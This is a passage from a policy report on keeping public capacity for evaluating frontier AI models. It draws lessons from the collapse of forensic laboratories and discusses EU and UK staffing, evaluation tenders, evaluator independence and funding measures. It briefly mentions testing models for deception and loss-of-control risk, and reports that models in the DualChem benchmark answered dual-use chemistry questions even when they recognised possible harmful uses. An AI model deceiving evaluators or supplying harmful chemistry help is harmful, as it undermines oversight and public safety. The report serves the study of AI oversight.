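The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover these incidents. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that come from a model's development, so the Commission has a reasonable case, at least for models that the companies later sold in the EU. If the Commission lost, its powers might not cover the testing and internal use of unreleased models, where AISI says some risks now arise.

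In September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models if necessary (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission was still questioning the two companies about the incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It had not announced any fine or evaluation under Article 92. A developer would almost certainly challenge a recall in court, and the Commission would then need test results good enough to defend its decision.

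### Staff in Brussels

Before its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* had earlier counted more than 125 staff and reported a plan to hire another 35 within the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. The AI Office therefore either hired more slowly than it intended or lost staff.

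The AI Office has attracted some good researchers, including one from the UK's AISI, but senior posts stayed empty for a long time. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser, who helps to evaluate models, closed in December 2024. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported around August 2026 that Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, had the job. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office.

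According to Politis, 71 people work in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models. The Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the units to about 110 people if all are filled. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 by 2030. Some of the new staff will do the testing themselves. A call from EU Careers (2026) sought technology specialists to design benchmarks, run evaluations and investigate companies.

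### The €9 million tender

In May 2025, the Commission opened a €9 million tender for help with assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). A procurement adviser's forum post, *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the budget for each of the six lots. The yearly figures in the table assume that every contract lasts three years.

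| Lot | Budget | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.80 million | €600,000 |
| Cyberattacks | €2.00 million | €667,000 |
| Loss of control | €1.80 million | €600,000 |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.20 million | €400,000 |
| Wider social risks, such as discrimination | €1.20 million | €400,000 |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | €360,000 |
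| **Total** | **€9.08 million** | **€3.03 million** |

At least two lead contractors have announced their contracts. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) says that the non-profit leads the first lot, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and three other organisations as subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on manipulation. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, leads the work on social risks until the end of 2028, with Dutch, German, British and other collaborators.

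These are small sums. The six organisations on the first lot share about €600,000 a year, enough to employ roughly two technical people at IFP's American estimate. At the token prices AISI paid, the whole cyber budget would cover AISI's most expensive test on only two or three models, with nothing left for developing new tests. €9 million can't replace a public laboratory, even though developers may supply the tokens free and the AI Office's own staff will do some of the work.

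The tender is better designed than the price lists that weakened forensic laboratories. In its notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, the European Commission asks contractors to build tests that are private to the Commission, hold workshops with its staff and brief them regularly on new developments. If a contractor leaves, the Commission should still have the tests and some understanding of how they work. But the contractors will also carry out the hardest evaluations, such as attempts to break a model's safeguards and trials of how much it helps people. Officials who never run these evaluations may struggle to judge the results.

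AISI also buys some of its testing. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK. Quality made up 70% of each bid's score and price 20%, whereas price mattered most in police forensic tenders. The contract attracted 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations.

Governments may have hardly any choice of supplier for narrower work. SaferAI was the only bidder for a contract of about £64,000 to review AISI's methods for assessing risk, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site. SaferAI also works for the AI Office, and SecureBio (2026) notes that its European contract followed one from the US centre. If either organisation had to stop work, more than one government would lose a supplier at once.

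### Who pays the evaluators and who gives them access

METR, a Californian non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, depends on donations. It has not charged developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Not charging removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said this condition did not apply to its other published reports.

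Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people. It has received grants and has worked directly with developers, including on a 2025 study with OpenAI about reducing deception. Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, raised $80 million from investors in 2025, and its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. Like METR, both need developers' permission, and confidentiality agreements can limit what they publish.

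Developers have good reasons to hire honest evaluators, since an overlooked weakness can lead to a damaging attack. Evaluators also benefit from knowing a model well before they test it. But a developer can choose the evaluator, the questions and the time allowed, and can decline to renew the contract. A police force has the same power over a forensic laboratory, but it usually wants to know who committed the crime, while a developer about to release a model also has a commercial interest in a reassuring answer.

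Under Article 92, experts acting for the Commission can evaluate a model without the developer's invitation, but they must be independent of developers. A strict reading of this requirement would exclude companies that earn much of their income from developers, including some with the most experience of unreleased models. A lenient reading would let the Commission use those companies' skills, but some of their conflicts of interest would remain. The AI Office held a workshop on the question and published its findings as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

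Even an evaluator with full formal access learns a lot from talking to a developer's staff. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

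According to the AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the company has a right to protect.

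An outsider can't tell who was right without seeing the messages, but the dispute may make other employees more cautious either way. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An engineer who used to mention odd results to an evaluator may now ask a lawyer first, and the evaluator may never learn what to look for.

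### A chemistry test built by Scale AI

In October 2026 Scale AI, an American company that sells training data and testing services, released DualChem, a benchmark it had developed with the US centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 questions about realistic chemistry problems, such as how to synthesise a substance, whose answers someone could use for good or harm. The government chose the subject, experts chose the questions, and people with doctoral-level training reviewed them.

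Scale ran the test on about 30 models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67% right. With 600 questions, chance could move a score by about four percentage points either way, so the test can distinguish strong models from average ones but not models with similar scores. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for the question. Scale's researchers had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

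A government could use these results to press developers for better safeguards. They are weaker evidence of what an untrained person could make with a model's help, because that depends on laboratory skills and materials as well as correct answers. The centre would still need trials with people to measure that.

Scale and the centre worked under a cooperative research agreement. American law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities under such an agreement but not pay its partner, so Scale probably bore its own costs. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. The first test may therefore have been partly an investment in future sales. Eurofins made a similar investment in its method for recovering DNA from cartridges, but made almost no sales.

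Scale also has a large conflict of interest. In 2025 Meta, which develops its own AI models, paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, and Scale's chief executive moved to Meta. There is no sign that this affected DualChem, but a public testing centre should not have to rely on a company Meta part-owns to judge models made by Meta or its rivals.

The centre can reduce this risk if it holds all the questions, has its own chemists check them and runs the test itself. Fenkell said the questions had to stay out of models' training data for the results to be trustworthy. But testing a closed model normally means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so their secrecy also depends on what the developer agrees to do with them.

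### How stable the evaluators are

Meta's purchase of a large share of Scale is the clearest recent example of a developer disrupting a supplier's business. OpenAI and Google, both Scale customers, cut back their work with it, and in July 2025 Scale laid off about 14% of its staff. Most of the disruption affected Scale's training-data business, which is much larger than its evaluation business, but an evaluator that serves rival developers would face the same difficulty if one of them bought a large share of it.

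Other deals have involved companies that help businesses test their own AI applications, which is a different service from testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI agreed to buy one, Promptfoo, in March 2026. In 2025 the security companies Check Point and F5 bought Lakera and CalypsoAI respectively. The OpenAI purchase could make its competitors reluctant to use Promptfoo, although they can keep using a copy of the basic software, which was already open source.

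None of this resembles the collapse of Key Forensic Services, and there is no well-known case of a leading frontier evaluator closing in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence of instability is thin. But most of these organisations are only a few years old, and Key failed six years after the state closed its own laboratory. Several non-profit evaluators also depend on a few philanthropic donors. If a major donor changed its priorities, an evaluator could lose much of its income at once, even while governments still needed its work.

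Relying on investors carries other risks. A company like Irregular can grow quickly, but its investors will eventually want a return, perhaps through a sale to a larger security company or even an AI developer. Government contracts could give evaluators a steadier income, but the Commission's tender, at about €3 million a year across six lots, is far too small to support many of them.

### Audits required by law

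New laws will create more work for evaluators. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law may cover only a handful of companies.

The number of auditors they will need depends on what each audit involves. If each of eight developers needed a team of ten for three months a year to check whether it follows its own safety rules, the audits would take 20 person-years of work annually. That is about a fifth of AISI's technical staff, and accounting and consulting firms could supply some of the work. If each audit instead required 40 specialists to test models for six months, the total would be 160 person-years, more than AISI could supply even if it did nothing else. There will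 probably be enough people by 2028 for the lighter kind of audit, but not for the heavier kind.

Independence will be harder to find than staff. A firm that advises a developer on its safety rules should not then audit those rules, and a firm that wants more work from the developer has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists recommends federally funded research centres, which avoid this problem, but the limits on their outside work may also stop them from doing audits that developers pay for.

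The EU's code of practice already allows for a shortage of evaluators. Developers that sign it are expected to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, except models similar to ones already shown to be safe. But a developer is also excused if it makes a proper search and can't find a qualified evaluator. This is fair to the developer, but it means that if there are too few evaluators, a developer can comply with the code and still release a model that no independent evaluator has tested.

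## Measures that could keep public capacity, judged against the cases

Independent evaluators are scarce, and most need a developer's permission to test a new model, so a government can't leave AI testing entirely to them. The history of forensic science suggests several ways to keep public capacity, but the two fields differ in many ways that matter.

| | Forensic testing in England and Wales | AI evaluation | Does the comparison hold? |
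| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who faces the test | A suspect, through exhibits the police collect | A developer, through a model it built and wants to sell | No |
| Who pays | Almost entirely the police | Taxpayers, donors, investors and developers | Partly |
| Who controls access | The police, who hold the exhibits | The developer, except for open-weight models | No |
| How fast methods age | Over years | Within months | Partly, as unused AI skills fade sooner |
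| Who can contest a result | The defence, on low legal aid rates | Nobody has a right to | No |
| What happens when a provider leaves | Police pay to keep it running while they find a replacement | Another evaluator can take over if the developer agrees | Partly |

Forensic laboratories were short of money because the police paid them too little. Higher fees could have kept them financially sound, and would help private AI evaluators in the same way. But paying suppliers more would not stop rich AI developers from outbidding a government for its own scientists.

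Access is an even bigger difference, because even the best public laboratory can't test a new model that its developer withholds.

### A protected core of public staff

A law could set a minimum number of technical staff at a public testing body and list the tests they must build and run themselves. Ministers could still buy extra work, but they couldn't contract out everything or close the body without going back to Parliament. For the US, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an expanded centre, "CAISI+", that would run its own testing platforms and coordinate the response to crises.

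IFP's minimal budget of $26 million a year would pay for a core of about 57 people. Britain already spends more than that on AISI, so a protected core there would require no extra money, though it would give ministers less freedom.

The best argument for keeping a public laboratory is that the Home Office had none to consult after the FSS closed, while the Dutch state can still judge the work it buys from Eurofins. Public ownership alone guarantees little, though, since police digital units are public and still have a backlog.

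A harder problem is that there may be nobody able to check the core's work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, recommends a central evaluation body because the skills are too rare to spread across many police forces. It also warns that the central body could become "the only body positioned to evaluate those evaluations". AISI chose its own reviewer after its July incident. Parliament could instead appoint an outside evaluator to repeat a sample of the core's tests every year.

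Some people would rather build up private auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for private audits with deep access to companies' secrets, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments' expertise. Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers, who would volunteer in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. But a government can't oversee certifiers unless it can tell good work from bad, so Ball's system would need a public core too, though perhaps a smaller one.

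### A legal right of access

A right of access would let a public body demand a model before release. In October 2026 the British government announced plans to change the law on AI security (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The same month it tabled a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that, according to Smith (2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*), would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory access among ten critical gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety.

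The AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic supports the measure, because officials could demand what the companies had not volunteered. AISI's 17 days without new models are weaker evidence for it, because a British law might not have outweighed the White House's request.

A law that requires testing still needs staff to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposal for compulsory testing by the US centre before models are released. Under the proposal, the centre could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that the centre had enough staff to do the testing.

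This might mean testing roughly 30 models a year, twice as many as AISI tested annually in its first two years. The estimate assumes that five leading developers each release a model about every two months, the average gap given by Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The law should let the testing body choose which models to test, and the body's deadline should start only when the developer has provided full access. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to be able to report insufficient evidence as a finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

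It is less clear who should enforce the right. The campaign group ControlAI wants AISI to become a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that this would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. It also recommends keeping technical details, such as thresholds and the form of access, out of the main law so that officials could update them. In forensic science, laboratories test and a separate regulator enforces. Similarly, a minister or a regulator other than AISI could demand a test and AISI could run it, which would give AI companies' engineers less reason to be guarded with AISI's staff.

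### Funding for several years

A testing body with a five-year budget can offer permanent jobs and begin work that takes longer than a year. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that all twelve African evaluation projects it studied ran on temporary resources, such as research grants and credits from technology companies. Some did high-quality work, but none documented having all three things that lasting oversight needs: a permanent team, its own computing power and a mandate to follow models for several years.

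The US centre has a milder form of this problem. A two-year loan supplied about a third of its 2026 funding. If nothing replaces the loan, the centre will have enough money to employ roughly 22 people instead of 33.

Funding for several years need not cost more in total, but it makes budgets harder to cut in a crisis or adjust. The computing needed for a good cyber test has risen so quickly that a five-year plan made in 2023 would have been badly wrong by 2026. A government could therefore fix staff funding for five years and review computing funding every year.

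Such a promise protects a body only if the body's income matches its work. Restructuring money didn't save the FSS, because police orders kept falling. A later government can also break the promise, although it would have to do so openly.

### Pay, secondments and moves to developers

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has recruited well despite paying less than private companies. Keeping staff may be harder. Key Forensic Services lost scientists to better-paid police jobs, and AI developers can offer much larger pay rises.

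IFP suggests that the US centre pay senior researchers above the normal federal limit, using either NIST's special authority for senior scientists or posts outside the ordinary hiring rules. In Britain, paying 20 senior people £150,000 a year above the usual scale would cost £3 million a year before taxes and pensions, less than 5% of AISI's original annual budget. A developer can always offer more, so the extra pay would delay departures without preventing them. Higher salaries for some may also annoy colleagues on normal pay. The measure makes most sense for the few people whose departure would end a line of testing.

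Secondments cost less. American agencies can lend the centre staff free of charge, and other institutions can send people on temporary assignments, though IFP considers these only a stopgap. A secondee who leaves after two years takes most of what they learned with them. Pairing each secondee with a permanent employee would keep more of that knowledge at the centre. Secondees would also bring in new methods.

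People who move between developers and government also need rules. Kalkar and colleagues support a rule that evaluators should not test a company if they or their immediate family hold its shares. The rule is sensible but could exclude some of the most experienced people, because former employees of a developer may still hold its shares. In a letter from the House of Commons science committee, Onwurah asked the AI minister whether some conflicts are too serious for such a rule and require a change of job. Leading the evaluation of a company while negotiating a job there would be a clear example.

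Staff who leave for a developer could first spend six months working for neither the government nor the developer. A long unpaid ban would put off good applicants who expect to return to industry, so the government should pay their salaries during those months. If ten people a year did this on salaries of £120,000, it would cost £600,000 a year.

### Retainers for rare skills

A retainer would pay biologists to stay available for tests that a government seldom runs. The closest published model is Pearse's proposal for fibres and other rare forensic skills. Pearse told the Lords committee that these services could flourish on little more than they already earn. In AI testing, six specialists at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each would cost $2.1 million a year, or 2.5% of IFP's budget for a full US centre.

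A government that retains a team risks paying for skills that have faded. Kalkar and colleagues suggest using a check from forensic laboratories, which test their staff on samples with known answers. Where possible, the tests should look like ordinary work so that staff don't know when to make a special effort. A government could give the team an unnamed older model whose abilities it has already measured thoroughly, and see whether the team reaches the same result.

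Before paying a retainer, a government should find out whether it already employs the right people. IFP expects the US centre to develop tests for biological, chemical and nuclear risks with other departments, such as Energy and Homeland Security, which have experts in these fields. Those experts have regular work between AI tests, which helps keep their skills current. But their own departments will want them back in an emergency, so any agreement to share them should guarantee a minimum number of days for AI testing.

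### Several suppliers and a plan for exit

The police had a plan for their forensics market before Cellmark failed. The Forensic Capability Network's *Forensic Marketplace Strategic Plan* (2021) aimed to move away from crises by combining public and private laboratories, with ten work packages for different parts of the system. Three years later the police had only one large supplier left. A plan needs funding and someone with the authority to change contracts before a supplier runs out of cash.

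For AI evaluation, each contract could require the supplier to give notice, hand over its tests and records, and finish work in progress. The government could set aside three months of fees, since Key took about three months to complete its open cases. A second supplier could do a small share of the work each year. This would cost more than using one company, but the government would have another supplier that already knows the work.

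Some proposals aim to create more suppliers. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) would direct £10 million of AISI's budget to companies developing priority testing technologies and give them free use of public computers. The £10 million was about 15% of AISI's annual budget at the time, which is a lot to take from the public core. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would have AISI help set requirements for sensitive work, with the accreditation service UKAS certifying firms that meet them. In September 2026 California passed a law under which evaluators can earn an official designation, but developers don't have to use designated evaluators. Certification can help a buyer find competent firms, but it doesn't give those firms an income, and Cellmark was accredited while it was going broke.

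Splitting the work can also make the problem worse if there is only enough of it for one good team, as with fibres. A single supplier and a few public employees who could take over would then be safer. Two evaluators also give little protection if both depend on the same developer's permission, because they can lose access at the same time.

### Publicly owned tests and tools

A government can write its contracts so that it owns the questions, software and transcripts it pays for. The European Commission's tender already asks for private tests, while AISI gives away its Inspect software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the industry standard, which would lower costs for new evaluators and increase the number of people who know how to use it. The main expense is maintenance, for which five engineers would cost $1.75 million a year at IFP's rate.

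The FSS's archive, which survived the closure, shows the value of ownership, but test questions go out of date much faster than case files. Models improve until the questions are too easy, and developers may learn the answers, so a set of questions from 2026 might be of little use for evaluating a model in 2028. Transcripts should stay useful for longer, because investigators can search them again for behaviour that nobody was looking for at the time. AISI promised to do this after its July incident. A government should also own the instructions for building and grading a test, so that its staff can replace outdated questions.

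### Shared work among national institutes

National institutes can share the cost of building tests and check one another's results. In May 2026 AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to work together on evaluation methods and share research. Public and private forensic laboratories in Britain and Ireland run joint quality exercises through their association, as Pearse told the Lords committee. AI institutes could do the same by each testing the same model on a fixed set of tasks, then investigating any differences in their scores.

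But taking part in a joint test doesn't mean an institute could run one alone. Adan and colleagues traced the roles of ten institutes in three international exercises. In each exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the software for analysing the results. Kenya designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the 2025 exercise on AI agents, but there is no record of it running a model. Canada has no recorded role in running models either, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation, and either country may have preferred its role.

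This division of labour may affect quality. Automated grading in the agent exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but the leading institutes controlled the grading software. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant have its own access to models and computing, lead part of the exercise, and keep the tools it helped to build.

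Sharing costs much less than duplicating everything, although giving ten institutes direct access would make leaks more likely. Sharing can't protect members from a shock that affects them all. If Washington asked American developers to deal only with US agencies, every other institute would lose access at the same time. Each country therefore still needs people who can test open-weight models on its own computers.

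### A levy on developers

A government could fund testing through a compulsory charge on developers. Unlike the credits that OpenAI and Anthropic promised to Britain's biosecurity laboratory, a company could not withhold a levy because it disliked a result. Kalkar and colleagues set out a detailed version to pay private evaluators, which a government could adapt for a public body:

- The law makes companies pay in advance, with smaller charges for smaller firms.
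- A separate administrator collects the money and assigns the evaluators, considering price only among bids that meet the technical requirements.
- A developer can object to an evaluator that has a conflict of interest or lacks qualifications, but can't choose its own.
- A reserve pays for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto its use.

American law already imposes similar charges. Listed companies pay for the body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues contrast these charges with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could try another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating.

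Voluntary funds are easier to set up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one under an independent non-profit, and cites the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute originally ran. But companies can stop contributing. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts, and the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

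If five developers split the $84 million annual cost of a full US centre equally, each would pay $16.8 million. If the centre charged per release instead, the fee would be $2.8 million for each of 30 models a year. But the centre could then face the same problem as the FSS, with income falling while its costs stayed fixed. It would also have a financial reason to encourage releases. A fixed yearly charge would avoid both problems.

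A levy still makes a testing body depend on the industry's money, and companies may demand faster or gentler reviews in return. A British levy would also fall mostly on American companies, which could provoke the US government. Britain can easily fund AISI from general taxation, so a levy makes more sense in the US, where Congress has given the centre so little money.

### A duty to publish and a separate reporting line

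Officials reportedly ordered the US centre to pause its public reports on AI models, and they didn't have to change any law to do it. A legal duty to publish would make such a pause harder. For example, the law could give the testing body three months after each evaluation to publish its main conclusion, how long it had access to the model, and how many tokens it used. The body could still keep its test questions and any dangerous details secret.

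The duty should also cover developers' refusals to give AISI a model before release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public about these refusals. Publishing a list of them would cost almost nothing and put some pressure on developers, even without a legal right of access.

Developers may respond to public summaries of test results by sharing less. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to employees', but Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication soon followed. Agreeing what the summary will include before a test starts would reassure companies that their secrets are safe and stop them from negotiating over a bad result afterwards.

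Independence from ministers and from developers also matters. ControlAI wants Congress to turn the US centre into an independent agency outside its parent department. AISI helps developers improve their safeguards and then tests their later models, but participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that no organisation should provide services to a developer and later audit it. AISI could keep the two jobs in separate teams, as Scotland separates forensic scientists from investigators.

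Advisers outside government may not reach ministers as quickly as AISI's directors did in November. AISI could therefore stay inside government and advise ministers every day, but have a legal right to publish its conclusions and brief a parliamentary committee without their approval. Ministers would still control its budget and appointments, so this measure would work better alongside a protected core and long-term funding.

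### Warning signs to track each year

Capacity can shrink for years before anyone decides to close a laboratory. An official could track the signs below using records that a testing body should already have. Adan and colleagues ask similar questions about who controls an evaluation and whether its participants could repeat it. No research supports exact thresholds, so the ones here are only starting points.

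| Sign | What to count | When to worry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff turnover | Technical staff who leave, and how many join developers | More than a fifth leave in a year |
| Ability to repeat tests | Share of the year's tests that staff could rerun without a developer or contractor | The share falls two years in a row |
| Dependence on one supplier | Largest supplier's share of outside spending, and bidders per contract | Above half, or only one bidder |
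| Access before release | Working days with each model, and refusals | Usually under 20 days, or any refusal |
| Free computing | Share of test tokens that developers supply free | Above half without a guaranteed minimum |
| Rare skills | People who can run and interpret each kind of test | Fewer than three |
| Publication | Share of completed tests with a public summary | Reports on domestic developers become rare |

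The share of tests an institute could repeat without outside help is the most revealing of these, but it needs careful interpretation. Suppose an institute runs 200 tests in a year, 70 of them on open-weight models using public computers. If ten of those 70 rely on a contractor's private questions, the institute could repeat 60 of the 200 without help, or 30%. That share would fall if the institute lost staff, but it would also fall if the institute gained access to more closed models, which would be an improvement. Officials should therefore publish the number of tests as well as the percentage.

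Turnover can mislead in the same way. Some staff movement brings in new methods, and if nobody leaves, the body may have stopped hiring people whom AI developers want to recruit. Losing two biologists can also matter more than losing ten software engineers, so the table counts rare skills separately.

Someone outside the testing body has to collect the figures. The Home Office refused to collect some of the equivalent data on forensic science, and later cut back the team that monitored the market. If a parliamentary committee received the figures every year, it could at least ask why if they stopped.
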